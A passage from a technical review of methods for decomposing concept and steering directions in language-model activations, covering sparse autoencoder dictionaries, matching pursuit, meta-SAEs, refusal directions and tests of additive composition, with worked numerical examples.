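The simulation also suits ICON's rule of giving the shared part to the stronger concept. The concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, so the strong overlaps were between a relevant concept and an irrelevant one, and the rule was usually right. If two real components of a concept overlap, the rule gives the weaker one too little credit.

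The rule is also unstable when two concepts are almost equally strong. With a single target, it ranks concepts by the size of their correlation with that target. In the example, A's cosine with the target is 0.70. Using cosines in place of correlations, the rule gives A 0.49 and B 0.02 if B's cosine is 0.69, but it gives B 0.50 and A 0.02 if B's cosine is 0.71.

ICON did well on real images. In one test, Rane and colleagues added a microscope-lens artefact to skin photographs and examined a classifier that had never seen the artefact in training. As they raised the correlation between the artefact and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance ICON assigned to the artefact stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while a linear classifier's score for it rose to as much as 12% of the total. In networks trained on images with the artefact, the importance ICON assigned to it at the output rose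 to 43% as the artefact became more common in the melanoma images.

They also applied ICON to a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex, and binge drinking itself explained almost nothing more. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This drop supports ICON's result better than the decomposition alone does, because it shows that most of the network's above-chance accuracy depended on the correlation between sex and binge drinking.

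### When a relevant component is missing

None of these remedies can correct for a relevant component that is missing from the fit, because the remaining weights absorb part of its effect. Suppose a fit with all the components gives weight $w_i$ to component $i$ and $w_m$ to component $m$. If component $m$ is left out, the weight on component $i$ becomes

$$w_i' = w_i + a_i w_m,$$

where $a_i$ is the weight on component $i$ when the missing component is itself fitted as a sum of the remaining ones. If the missing component is perpendicular to all the others, every $a_i$ is zero and the other weights stay the same.

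The weights can be misleading when the fit leaves out a direction that the concepts share. In the earlier example, jealousy, superiority and relevance share only a coordinate of 0.6 on an axis of unpleasantness. A vector fit of jealousy to superiority and relevance gives each a weight of 0.26, with an R² of 0.19. When the unpleasantness direction is added as a third component, it gets a weight of 0.6, the weights on superiority and relevance fall to exactly zero, and R² rises to 0.36.

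Rane and colleagues recommend including every concept that has labels. That makes sense in a search for shortcuts, but it can hide which concepts the model uses to compute another. If envy has nearly the same direction as jealousy, adding envy to the components for jealousy would leave superiority and relevance with weights near zero, even if the model computes both jealousy and envy from those two.

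## What changes when the components come from a learned dictionary?

When a researcher picks the components, the fit can only include those the researcher thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies thousands of candidate directions learned from ordinary text, and a researcher can search them for the few that together best approximate the jealousy direction. The search might turn up a component that no psychologist has proposed. But with thousands of candidates, some combination will fit almost any target, so R² means little unless it is reported with the number of components used and the size of the dictionary.

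### Thousands of candidates

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $h$, they compute

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $f$ has one number for each dictionary entry, called a feature. The function $\sigma$ makes most of these numbers zero and the rest positive. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results. The two $b$'s are constants called biases. Training brings $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the candidate components for a decomposition.

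One public SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. If they span the space, infinitely many sets of weights fit any target exactly, even a random one, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. A ridge penalty makes the solution unique but usually spreads the weight over nearly all 16,384 directions.

A more useful question is how few directions a good fit needs. The $k/d$ baseline for random directions still doesn't apply when the number is limited, because the search selects the directions that happen to fit best. In 2,304 dimensions, one random direction explains 0.04% of a random target on average. By a rough calculation, the best of 16,384 random directions explains about 0.75%, or 17 times as much.

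*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that selecting directions from a large dictionary can explain much of the variance even when the directions are random. It approximates lists of numbers that describe pixels on a map, using about 16 directions per pixel from a dictionary of 1,024. On one dataset, random dictionary directions explained 78% of the variance, compared with 70% for the 16 directions of highest variance. A trained dictionary explained 97%.

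A dictionary can also fit well without containing the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations in 100 dimensions, each a sum of about 20 features out of a possible 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. One recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

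On real activations from language models, SAEs in which some part had to stay random or close to it reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for normal SAEs, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of interpretability. One of these restricted versions is less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps the required cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point.

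The matching control for a concept direction is to run the same search on a random dictionary of the same size. Drawing the random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations makes the control stricter, because they then tend to align with the same high-variance axes as real concept directions.

### Greedy pursuit

Checking every possible set of five directions from a dictionary of 16,384 would take about 10¹⁹ fits. Matching pursuit avoids this by choosing one direction at a time:

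1. Start with the whole target as the residual.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every dictionary direction, all scaled to length 1, and choose the direction with the largest dot product, ignoring its sign.
3. Add that direction to the fit, with the dot product as its weight, and subtract the same amount from the residual.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of components or when the residual is small enough.

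Each round leaves the residual perpendicular to the direction just chosen. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also restates the classic result that the fit converges to the target's projection onto the dictionary's span as the number of rounds grows without limit. If the dictionary spans the whole space, that projection is the target itself, so the fit is informative only if the procedure stops early.

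Weights from earlier rounds may no longer be the best fit after later rounds. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by refitting all the weights after each choice, which keeps the residual perpendicular to every direction chosen so far. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses plain matching pursuit as the encoder of an SAE and reports that the residuals are often nearly perpendicular to the directions already chosen, even without refitting.

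Greedy choices can miss the best combination, as an invented example shows. The target is (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the dictionary contains A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). A and B together fit the target exactly. But C has the highest cosine with the target, so the search takes C first:

| Components chosen | R² without refitting | R² with refitting |
|---|---|---|
| C | 72% | 72% |
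| C and A | 76% | 78% |
| C, A and B | 80% | 100% |

After the third round, refitting gives C a weight of zero. A researcher who had stopped after two components would have reported C as the main one.

Something similar could easily happen with jealousy. A large dictionary may well contain a direction for envy, which the search would probably select first. Researchers should therefore screen out near-synonyms beforehand, as with hand-picked components.

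A related method, orthogonal least squares, chooses whichever direction shortens the residual most after refitting. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses it to select small groups of SAE directions for steering and combines them with positive and negative weights. The paper cautions that a useful combination doesn't show that any single feature represents one meaningful concept.

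### Why the encoder gives the wrong answer

When a trained SAE's encoder is given a concept direction as if it were an activation, it can return mostly the same top features as it does for a vector of zeros, which contains no features. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) compared the two inputs using a direction for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B. Four of the five most active features were the same for both. The top feature, number 4888, had a value of 95.04 for corrigibility and 89.06 for the zero vector. They repeated the test with directions for six other behaviours, and the same two features ranked highest every time.

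These values come mostly from the encoder's biases. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along feature 4888 regardless of the text, and the SAE has learned a bias of about 86 to cancel it. Taking a difference in means removes that component, because it is present in the activations for both sets of texts. The bias then has nothing to cancel and makes the feature look very active. Scaling the direction up to the length of a normal activation doesn't restore the missing component.

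The encoder also can't give negative weights. A difference in means needs them because it contains whatever distinguishes the negative texts as well as the positive ones. Among the features that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features with the largest differences were stronger on the negative side. The encoder gives all these features a value of zero.

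When weights can't be negative, a feature that should have a negative weight can cause a different feature to get a positive one. Feature 14004 was active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so its weight should have been negative. Its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, and the encoder gave feature 3517 a positive weight even though that feature was rarely active on either set of prompts. Non-negative least squares can produce the same error. If the target were exactly the reverse of feature 14004's direction, feature 3517 alone would explain 0.82², or 67%, of its squared length.

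Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding the positive and negative texts separately and subtracting afterwards. If $\bar{f}$ is the average list of feature values for a set of texts and $\bar{e}$ is the SAE's average error on them, the difference in means is

$$t = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{f}^{+} - \bar{f}^{-}) + (\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-}).$$

The decoder bias cancels, the encoder receives only real activations, and the weights in the first bracket can be negative. But the error term may be large. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance in activations could still miss most of a direction that accounts for 1% of that variance.

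Even with signed weights, the best description of a direction might depend on the texts that produce the activations. Mayne and colleagues point out that adding the same vector could weaken one feature in some activations and strengthen an opposite feature in others.

### Signed weights on dictionary directions

Another option is to discard the encoder and fit a linear combination of the decoder directions to the target. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues did this in *Line of Sight* (2025) for LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. Their targets were differences between the model's average activations for two kinds of object. The dictionary had about 32,000 directions, learned from both images and text.

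Each direction had a weight, which could be negative, and a switch that turned it on or off. Gradient descent adjusted both to minimise

$$1 - \cos(t, \hat{t}\,) + \lambda \times \text{(expected number of directions switched on)},$$

where $\hat{t}$ is the fitted sum. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser fit. Unlike greedy pursuit, this method can drop a direction later if others make it redundant, though it may still miss the best combination.

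Fewer than 100 directions were enough to approximate the targets well, and random vectors were much harder to approximate. Rajaram and colleagues found that approximations using as few as 20 directions steered the model about as well as the original vector. The features with positive weights were active on images of one object, and those with negative weights on images of the other. A non-negative fit would have had trouble representing the contribution of the features with negative weights.

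The comparison with random vectors shows that the dictionary suits real activations, but it is a weak test of composition because any difference between average activations probably lies mostly in the dimensions that the SAE learned to reconstruct. A stricter control would use the difference between the average activations of two random mixtures of images, like Gangloff's pseudo-concepts. If those differences were just as easy to approximate, we could infer little about the objects from the sparse fit.

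### Steering Vector Dissection

An SAE trained on whole activations has to represent everything in a text, and much of that is irrelevant to the target. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained small SAEs directly on differences between activations. They call the method Steering Vector Dissection. It works as follows:

1. Collect an activation for each token of the responses in a positive and a negative dataset.
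2. Match each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch, and subtract.
3. Train an SAE with only 16 directions on these differences, with about four active for each.
4. Steer the model with each direction, and have a language model describe what changed.
5. Keep the directions whose descriptions are relevant, accurate and distinct.

The decoder has no bias, so every reconstructed difference is a weighted sum of the 16 directions. The weights are non-negative, but this is less limiting here because the SAE can learn a separate direction for moving away from a concept.

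Hiramatsu and colleagues tested two datasets and two layers in each of two models. When the positive set was medical questions and the negative set was general instructions, the surviving directions for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B represented cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and disease. The simple difference in means mixed these topics with others.

To measure this, they steered responses to 128 instructions, had a language model name the main concept in each response, and calculated how similar the names were. For that Qwen layer, the average similarity was 0.205 with the difference in means and 0.329 with the new directions. The new directions scored higher on average in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. Selection accounts for part of the gain, since filtering randomly chosen activation differences in the same way also improved consistency. The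 SAE did better than this control in most settings.

These results suggest that the directions have narrower effects than the difference in means, but they don't establish that the difference in means is built from these directions. Hiramatsu and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the differences as possible. Its directions had higher average consistency in five of the eight settings, and many of them represented other concepts, such as climate change. The SAE's directions also depend on its random starting point, the data and the number of directions allowed. Hiramatsu and colleagues therefore don't claim that their decomposition is the only correct one.

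The matching step also changes the target. For example, if the positive activations are the numbers 1 and 2 and the negative ones are 0 and 10, the difference in means is 1.5 − 5 = −3.5. But both positive activations are matched to 0, the closest negative one, so the average matched difference is +1.5. A good decomposition of the matched differences may therefore not be a good decomposition of the difference in means.

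### Taking the dictionary apart

Dictionary directions should be reasonably basic if they are used to approximate other concept directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by using dictionary directions as the targets. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to reconstruct 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 Small SAE, using a dictionary of 2,304 directions. The meta-SAE used about four directions per target on average and explained 55.47% of the variance.

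Many of the decompositions make sense. The direction for Albert Einstein splits into directions for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a target's parts and asked it to pick the target from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to find the target.

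They argue that the pressure to use few features at once makes SAEs merge concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. The larger SAE is sparser, but "blue square" is not a basic unit. As support, they found that the meta-SAE's directions closely resemble those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-SAE direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

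A random dictionary could not explain the result, since by a rough calculation the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a target in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Clustering could explain much of it. The SAE has about 21 targets for every direction in the meta-SAE, and large SAEs often contain many variants of one concept. If the targets formed 2,304 clusters and each target had a cosine of 0.745 with the centre of its cluster, the centres would explain 55.5% without combining any directions. The meta-SAE uses an average of four active directions, but this isn't evidence against clustering, because Leask and colleagues set that number in advance.

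Science, fame and Germany describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, so whatever is specific to Einstein could be in the 45% that the meta-SAE leaves out. The direction would also look the same whether the model built its representation of Einstein from parts such as "Germany" or first identified him by name and then retrieved the fact that he was a German scientist.

The research group EleutherAI takes the meta-SAE results as a sign that SAE features are partly arbitrary. One cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature encodes part of what a general feature would otherwise encode. For example, a feature for Einstein might also encode that he was German, so the feature for Germany stays off when his name appears. SAEs that divide information among their features differently can fit about equally well, which helps explain why training runs can produce different dictionaries. The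 SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied seem fairly stable, though. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

Leask and colleagues don't claim that the meta-SAE's directions are the basic units either. They also found that larger SAEs contain features that smaller ones lack. A small dictionary may therefore have broader directions but omit a relevant component, while a large one may include that component only as part of a more specific direction. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

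### Penalising directions that come apart

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to stop an SAE from learning composite directions in the first place. The method trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalises the main SAE for each direction $d_i$ that the meta-SAE can rebuild:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's approximation, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. For a direction of length 1 and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the penalty is 0.90 if the meta-SAE explains 90% of the direction and 0.37 if it explains none. The main SAE's training loss includes the average penalty multiplied by a strength $\lambda$.

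Levinson trained SAEs with 20,480 directions on GPT-2 Large. The best penalty setting reduced the average correlation between features' on-off patterns by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some features split in sensible ways. For example, an ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "too", while the penalised SAE had one for "too hot" and another for "me too". The penalty also increased reconstruction error by 9.3%.

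Levinson checked several other explanations. The average number of active features was the same with and without the penalty, and training a meta-SAE without applying the penalty had no systematic effect. In the results, the effect doesn't grow steadily with the penalty's strength, although Levinson writes that it does. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the average correlation fell by 3.8% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and by 7.5% at $\lambda = 0.3$, then rose by 2.8% at $\lambda = 1$. Levinson suggests that too strong a penalty pushes directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

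This is a problem for anyone using such a dictionary to test for compositional structure. If the model builds its directions for "red square" and "red circle" from a common direction for red, those two directions should be easy to rebuild from shared parts. The penalty discourages such overlap whether it comes from the model or from the SAE. How well a dictionary's directions decompose therefore depends partly on its training.

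### Shared and specific features of refusal

We can compare several related targets through the dictionary features they share. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Refusals based on safety or content policy formed one cluster, and those caused by missing information or limited abilities formed another.

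The typical cosines are hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts as their reference. As shown earlier, a shared reference can give unrelated directions a cosine of 0.5. With only 32 prompts on each side, noise could also lower the cosines. The clusters are better evidence of structure, since a shared reference would tend to raise all the cosines.

Joad and colleagues then looked for SAE features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on harmless prompts the model answered. They ranked the features for each kind of refusal and compared the lists. A small set of features, including ones for harmful requests and prohibited content, appeared across the lists. Many other features appeared in only one or a few of them, including those for harassment and for requests that treat the model as a person.

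To connect these features to the directions, Joad and colleagues rebuilt part of each prompt's activation using only its top-ranked refusal features. The average cosine between this reconstruction and the corresponding direction ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 across the kinds of refusal, equivalent to an R² of 72% to 94%. They conclude that the different directions are combinations of largely shared features.

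Some of this fit would be possible without any features specific to one kind of refusal. If all 11 directions had cosines of 0.5 with one another, their average would have a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 10 \times 0.5}{11}} \approx 0.74$$

with each of them, or an R² of 55%. The reported values are higher, so the features probably do capture some differences between the kinds of refusal. But the features were chosen for their link to refusal, and the comparison needs a control with equally active features that have no such link.

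A shared feature doesn't always have a single meaning, either. A language model described several of the shared features in terms of harm when given examples from one dataset, and in terms of the model's limited abilities when given examples from another. Some features in the common core may therefore mix several concepts, and Levinson's penalty is meant to split such features. Repeating the comparison with SAEs of different sizes would show whether the core remains when the dictionary is more detailed.

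## Which tests go beyond goodness of fit?

R² describes only where the target direction lies relative to the components. Researchers can steer with the fitted sum to see how the model responds to it, and they can leave some combinations of concepts out of the fit to test whether the same components predict them.

### Steering with the pieces

A steering test of a decomposition compares the effects of the target, the fitted sum, the residual and a random vector. Researchers rescale all four to the same length, because longer vectors usually have larger effects, then add each one at the same layer for the same texts and measure the behaviour that the target is supposed to control. If the behaviour claim is true, the fitted sum should change that behaviour about as much as the target does. Adding the residual tests whether the part of the target that the components miss also affects the behaviour,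 and the random vector provides a baseline for the effect of adding any vector of that length.

The table gives three invented cases. They assume pushes small enough that the effect is proportional to the size of the push. The target has length 1 and an effect of 1. "Own length" means the length of the sum or the residual in the fit, before any rescaling.

| What the model responds to | R² | Sum, rescaled | Residual, rescaled | Sum, own length | Residual, own length |
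|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own direction only | 90% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The residual ten times as strongly as the sum | 90% | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| The sum only | 20% | 2.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the middle case, R² is 90% but the fitted sum has less than a quarter of the target's effect. In the last case, R² is 20% but the sum works better than the target, because four fifths of the target's squared length has no effect. A random vector in thousands of dimensions would have an effect near zero in all three cases.

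The test is worth running at both the rescaled and original lengths. Rescaling makes the residual in the first case three times as long as it is in the target, so an effect of 0.32 is not evidence that the fit missed anything important. At their original lengths, the sum and the residual should have effects that add up to the target's. If they don't, the model is responding nonlinearly, and the test needs smaller interventions.

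A sum of the same components with random weights is a useful fifth vector to compare. If it steers as well as the fitted sum, the steering effect depends on the components but not on their weights. Shou and Guan steered with each component of jealousy separately, so their results don't show how well the weighted sum would steer.

### Re-weighting a task vector

In October 2026, Horiba and colleagues tested a decomposition by changing its weights. They decomposed a task vector into two components, one for recognising the possible labels in a classification task and one for choosing the right label. They built both from the unembedding vectors that score each label. For film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the recognition direction is the sum of the two labels' vectors, and the choice direction is their difference. With more labels, the choice direction is the correct label's vector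 minus the average of the others.

After fitting the task vector with their output-weighted version of least squares, they steered with

$$u(\alpha, \beta) = \alpha\, v_{\text{recognition}} + \beta\, v_{\text{choice}} + r.$$

Setting both weights to 1 gives back the original vector. At each layer, an automatic search tried 42 pairs of weights between 0 and 2 and kept the most accurate pair. Every candidate vector had the same length as the activation it was added to, so the search could change only the vector's direction.

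The experiments used two Llama and three Qwen models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The four datasets covered the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, whether a sentence is subjective, and news topics. Some task vectors came from prompts with an instruction, and others from prompts with four worked examples per label. Re-weighting helped mostly in the middle and later layers.

For the two Llama models, Horiba and colleagues also tested the chosen weights on 500 new texts per task. Accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 42.6 percentage points for instruction vectors and 7.7 points for example-based ones. The largest gains are weaker evidence about the components than their size suggests. In five of the eight instruction cases, the original vector's accuracy was below 15%, which is worse than guessing among the labels, so the model must often have answered with a word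 that wasn't one of them. Horiba and colleagues also picked the layer that suited the re-weighted vector, which may not be the best layer for the original.

The largest gain, from 0.4% to 84.2% on film reviews, came at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A fixed vector added there shifts each word's score by roughly the same amount for every review, so it can't indicate which reviews are positive. That information must already have been in the activation, and the vector made the model answer with a label. Horiba and colleagues offer a similar explanation for two cases they plotted, in which the best weights were large for recognition and small for choice. They reason that if the correct label already outscores the other label, it only has to outscore the rest of the vocabulary.

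They then added each component alone, on the two tasks with two labels. The recognition component strongly changed the model's preference for labels over other words, but hardly changed its preference between the labels. The choice component changed both preferences. At the last layer, much of this would follow from the construction, since adding the labels' own vectors raises their scores. Adding a component at an earlier layer is a real test, because later layers could have changed its effect.

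Horiba and colleagues repeated the search at the layer where the original vector worked best, replacing the two components with two random directions, and these sometimes improved accuracy too. The label-based components gave clearly larger gains than the random directions for instruction vectors, but the difference was smaller for example-based vectors. One reason for caution about these gains is that the search includes the original vector among its candidates and keeps the best one, so even with useless directions it can't do worse than the original on the texts it searches over.

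Large gains from random directions would still be surprising. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions account for 0.05% of a vector's squared length on average, so doubling or deleting that part should barely change the vector's direction. The output weighting might explain such gains if the random splits also used it, because it can give a random direction a very large weight to match the vector's effect on the labels.

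The method also failed on one harder task, recognising implied promises and refusals in Japanese financial answers. Re-weighting helped the smaller Llama model in later layers but did little or nothing for the larger one.

This study doesn't fully compare steering with the sum alone to steering with the residual alone. The residual stays in the steering vector at full weight, so the gains show that the two components give useful control, but not that they produce the original vector's effect. One of the search's starting points sets both weights to zero, which is the same as steering with the residual alone, so that accuracy could be reported without any new runs. Testing the sum alone would require a run with the two components and no residual.

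The same starting points could show whether the components' effects add up. Let $L(\alpha, \beta)$ be the logarithm of the odds of one answer over another. If each component contributes separately, then

$$L(2,2) - L(2,1) - L(1,2) + L(1,1) = 0.$$

The search tries all four of these settings. Horiba and colleagues discuss when such an additive rule should hold, but say they have not tested it. A fair test would drop the rescaling, because enlarging one component and then shrinking the whole vector also shrinks the other component, which alone could produce an interaction.

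### Building and combining personalities

Ma and colleagues prove a theorem about when their sum of perpendicular Big Five directions can produce a new persona. In symbols, the new persona's direction is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \gamma_1 \mu_1 + \dots + \gamma_5 \mu_5 + \kappa\, \mu_\perp,$$

where every $\mu$ has length 1 and the last term is the residual. Here R² is $1 - \kappa^2$, so a residual of length 0.3 means an R² of 91%. The theorem states that if $\kappa$ is small, a suitable weighted sum of the five trait vectors makes the model express the new persona almost fully, with an error that grows with $\kappa^2$.

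A high R² looks sufficient for steering here only because the theorem assumes that a persona's score rises as activations move along that persona's own direction, which is the first case in the table of steering effects. This assumption excludes the case in which a short residual produces most of the steering effect.

The conditions on the steering weights $\lambda_i$ are also odd. Both $\sum \lambda_i \gamma_i$ and $\sum \lambda_i \gamma_i^2$ must be greater than 1. For a persona that is the exact reverse of one trait, such as introversion, $\gamma$ is −1 for that trait and 0 for the rest, so $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ would both have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. The theorem as written therefore doesn't cover even this simple case, where the obvious approach is to subtract the trait vector. Ma and colleagues' experiments measure existing traits and don't test the synthesis of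 new ones.

Other researchers have combined traits in practice, with mixed results. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits, such as sarcastic, optimistic and angry. Another language model scored how strongly the responses expressed each trait, from 0 to 100. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its best score when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both lost more than 20. The results depended on whether the model already showed the traits without steering (the last row's first two counts follow by subtraction):

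| Traits shown without steering | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Neither | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Only 64 of the 171 pairs combined well. Some of the failures may come from steering too strongly. Adding two vectors at the same layer is the same as adding their sum. For vectors of equal length, that sum is 41% longer than either one if they are perpendicular and 73% longer if their cosine is 0.5. Zeng and colleagues ran no controls with random vectors of matching length, so we can't tell from the counts whether pairs failed because their traits conflict or because the summed vector was longer. If the extra length garbled the text, though, we would expect some destructive pairs among those with a default trait, and there were none. Rescaling each sum to the length of a single trait vector would help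 settle this.

Steering with the parts of a sum one at a time isn't enough to predict the effect of the sum, which is a reason to test the fitted sum itself.

*PERSONA* reports results closer to what vector arithmetic predicts. The researchers added and subtracted trait vectors, then scored the steered model's answers to scenarios based on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors gave high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

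A further experiment kept the outgoing vector at a weight of 1 and varied the weight of the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At the main steering layer, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. The paper concludes that the two vectors have independent effects. But the experiment shows only that the compassionate vector hardly affects extraversion, because the outgoing weight never varied and so any influence of the outgoing vector on the compassionate vector's effect was not tested.

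Another table in the same paper gives the scores for compassion without the outgoing vector. Putting the two sets of results together suggests an interaction:

| Weight of outgoing vector | Compassionate at −1 | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| 1 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 98.4 |

Subtracting the compassionate vector alone lowers the score by 19.0 points, but by only 5.7 points when the outgoing vector is present. If the effects were additive, the two drops would be equal. The rows come from separate experiments, so a difference in set-up could explain part of the gap. Running every combination of weights in one experiment would rule this out.

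### Why one target can't refute the additive rule

An experiment that crosses every value of each concept with every value of the others has a factorial design. For superiority and relevance, this means four kinds of text. Call their average activations $h_{00}$ (neither ingredient), $h_{10}$ (superiority only), $h_{01}$ (relevance only) and $h_{11}$ (both). If each ingredient adds the same vector whether or not the other is present, then

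$$h_{11} = h_{10} + h_{01} - h_{00}.$$

The right-hand side has no adjustable weights, so the first three averages predict the fourth, and the prediction can be wrong. Suppose that $h_{00}$ is (0, 0), $h_{10}$ is (2, 0) and $h_{01}$ is (0, 1). The additive rule predicts (2, 1) for texts with both ingredients. If the real average is (2, 4), the error is (0, 3) and R² is 1 − 9/20 = 55%.

An ordinary decomposition of the same data would fit perfectly. With (2, 4) as the target and (2, 0) and (0, 1) as the components, least squares gives weights of 1 and 4 and an R² of 100%. The weight of 4 includes the effect of the interaction. A researcher with only this target could not detect this, because least squares used the target to set the weights and no other data remain to test them.

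A family of targets makes prediction possible if the targets share vectors. Gangloff's mathematical structures are such a family, but each structure got its own weights. A stricter test would use an ingredient that several definitions share. For example, a monoid is a semigroup with an identity element, and a ring is a "rng" with an identity element. If adding an identity always adds the same vector, the step from semigroup to monoid should match the step from rng to ring, so a researcher could measure one step and use it to predict the other.

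For three concepts with values $A$, $B$ and $C$, the earlier split of activations into separate effects and interactions becomes

$$h(A,B,C) = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}.$$

The pair term $h_{AB}$ is the average over all combinations with those values of $A$ and $B$, minus $\mu$, $h_A$ and $h_B$. The three-way term is the remainder. The additive rule holds if the three pair terms and the three-way term are all zero.

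Computing R² for the additive part on the same combinations used to fit it can be misleading in small designs. If every combination had an unrelated random activation, the average R² would be

$$\frac{(n_1 - 1) + (n_2 - 1) + \dots + (n_k - 1)}{N - 1},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of values of concept $i$ and $N$ is the number of combinations.

| Design | Combinations | Average R² for random activations |
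|---|---|---|
| 2 concepts, 2 values each | 4 | 67% |
| 2 concepts, 4 values each | 16 | 40% |
| 3 concepts, 4 values each | 64 | 14% |
| 6 concepts, 2 values each | 64 | 10% |
| 3 concepts, 12 values each | 1,728 | 2% |

Holding out some combinations of concept values avoids this problem. Researchers fit one vector per concept value on the rest, add up the matching vectors for each held-out combination, and compare the sum with the real activation. For unrelated random activations, R² on the held-out combinations would be zero or negative on average. The fit has to use least squares, because simple averages become biased when combinations are missing. For example, if no training text has both superiority and relevance, the average over texts with superiority includes only texts about irrelevant fields.

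Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, ran this kind of test on embeddings of words, sentences and entities in knowledge graphs. They used addition to rebuild the embeddings of unseen combinations of attributes, then measured how close the results came to the actual embeddings. The additive structure was stronger later in training and, in transformers, in deeper layers, though it declined at the top layer. That decline is a further reason to run the test at every layer.

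A simpler test fixes every weight at 1 in advance. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) adds the embeddings of an adjective and a noun and compares the sum with the embedding of the phrase. In models from Google and Mistral, the sum of "red" and "ball" was almost as close to "red ball" as the near-synonym "red-colored ball", and closer than "ball is red-colored" or either word alone.

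Beating the single words is weak evidence. If a phrase has a cosine of $a$ with each word, and the words have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the phrase's cosine with their sum is

$$a \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}},$$

which is always larger than $a$ unless the words have identical directions. With $a = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.4$, it is 0.84. Coming close to a near-synonym is more impressive, since this formula doesn't guarantee it.

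### New combinations in images

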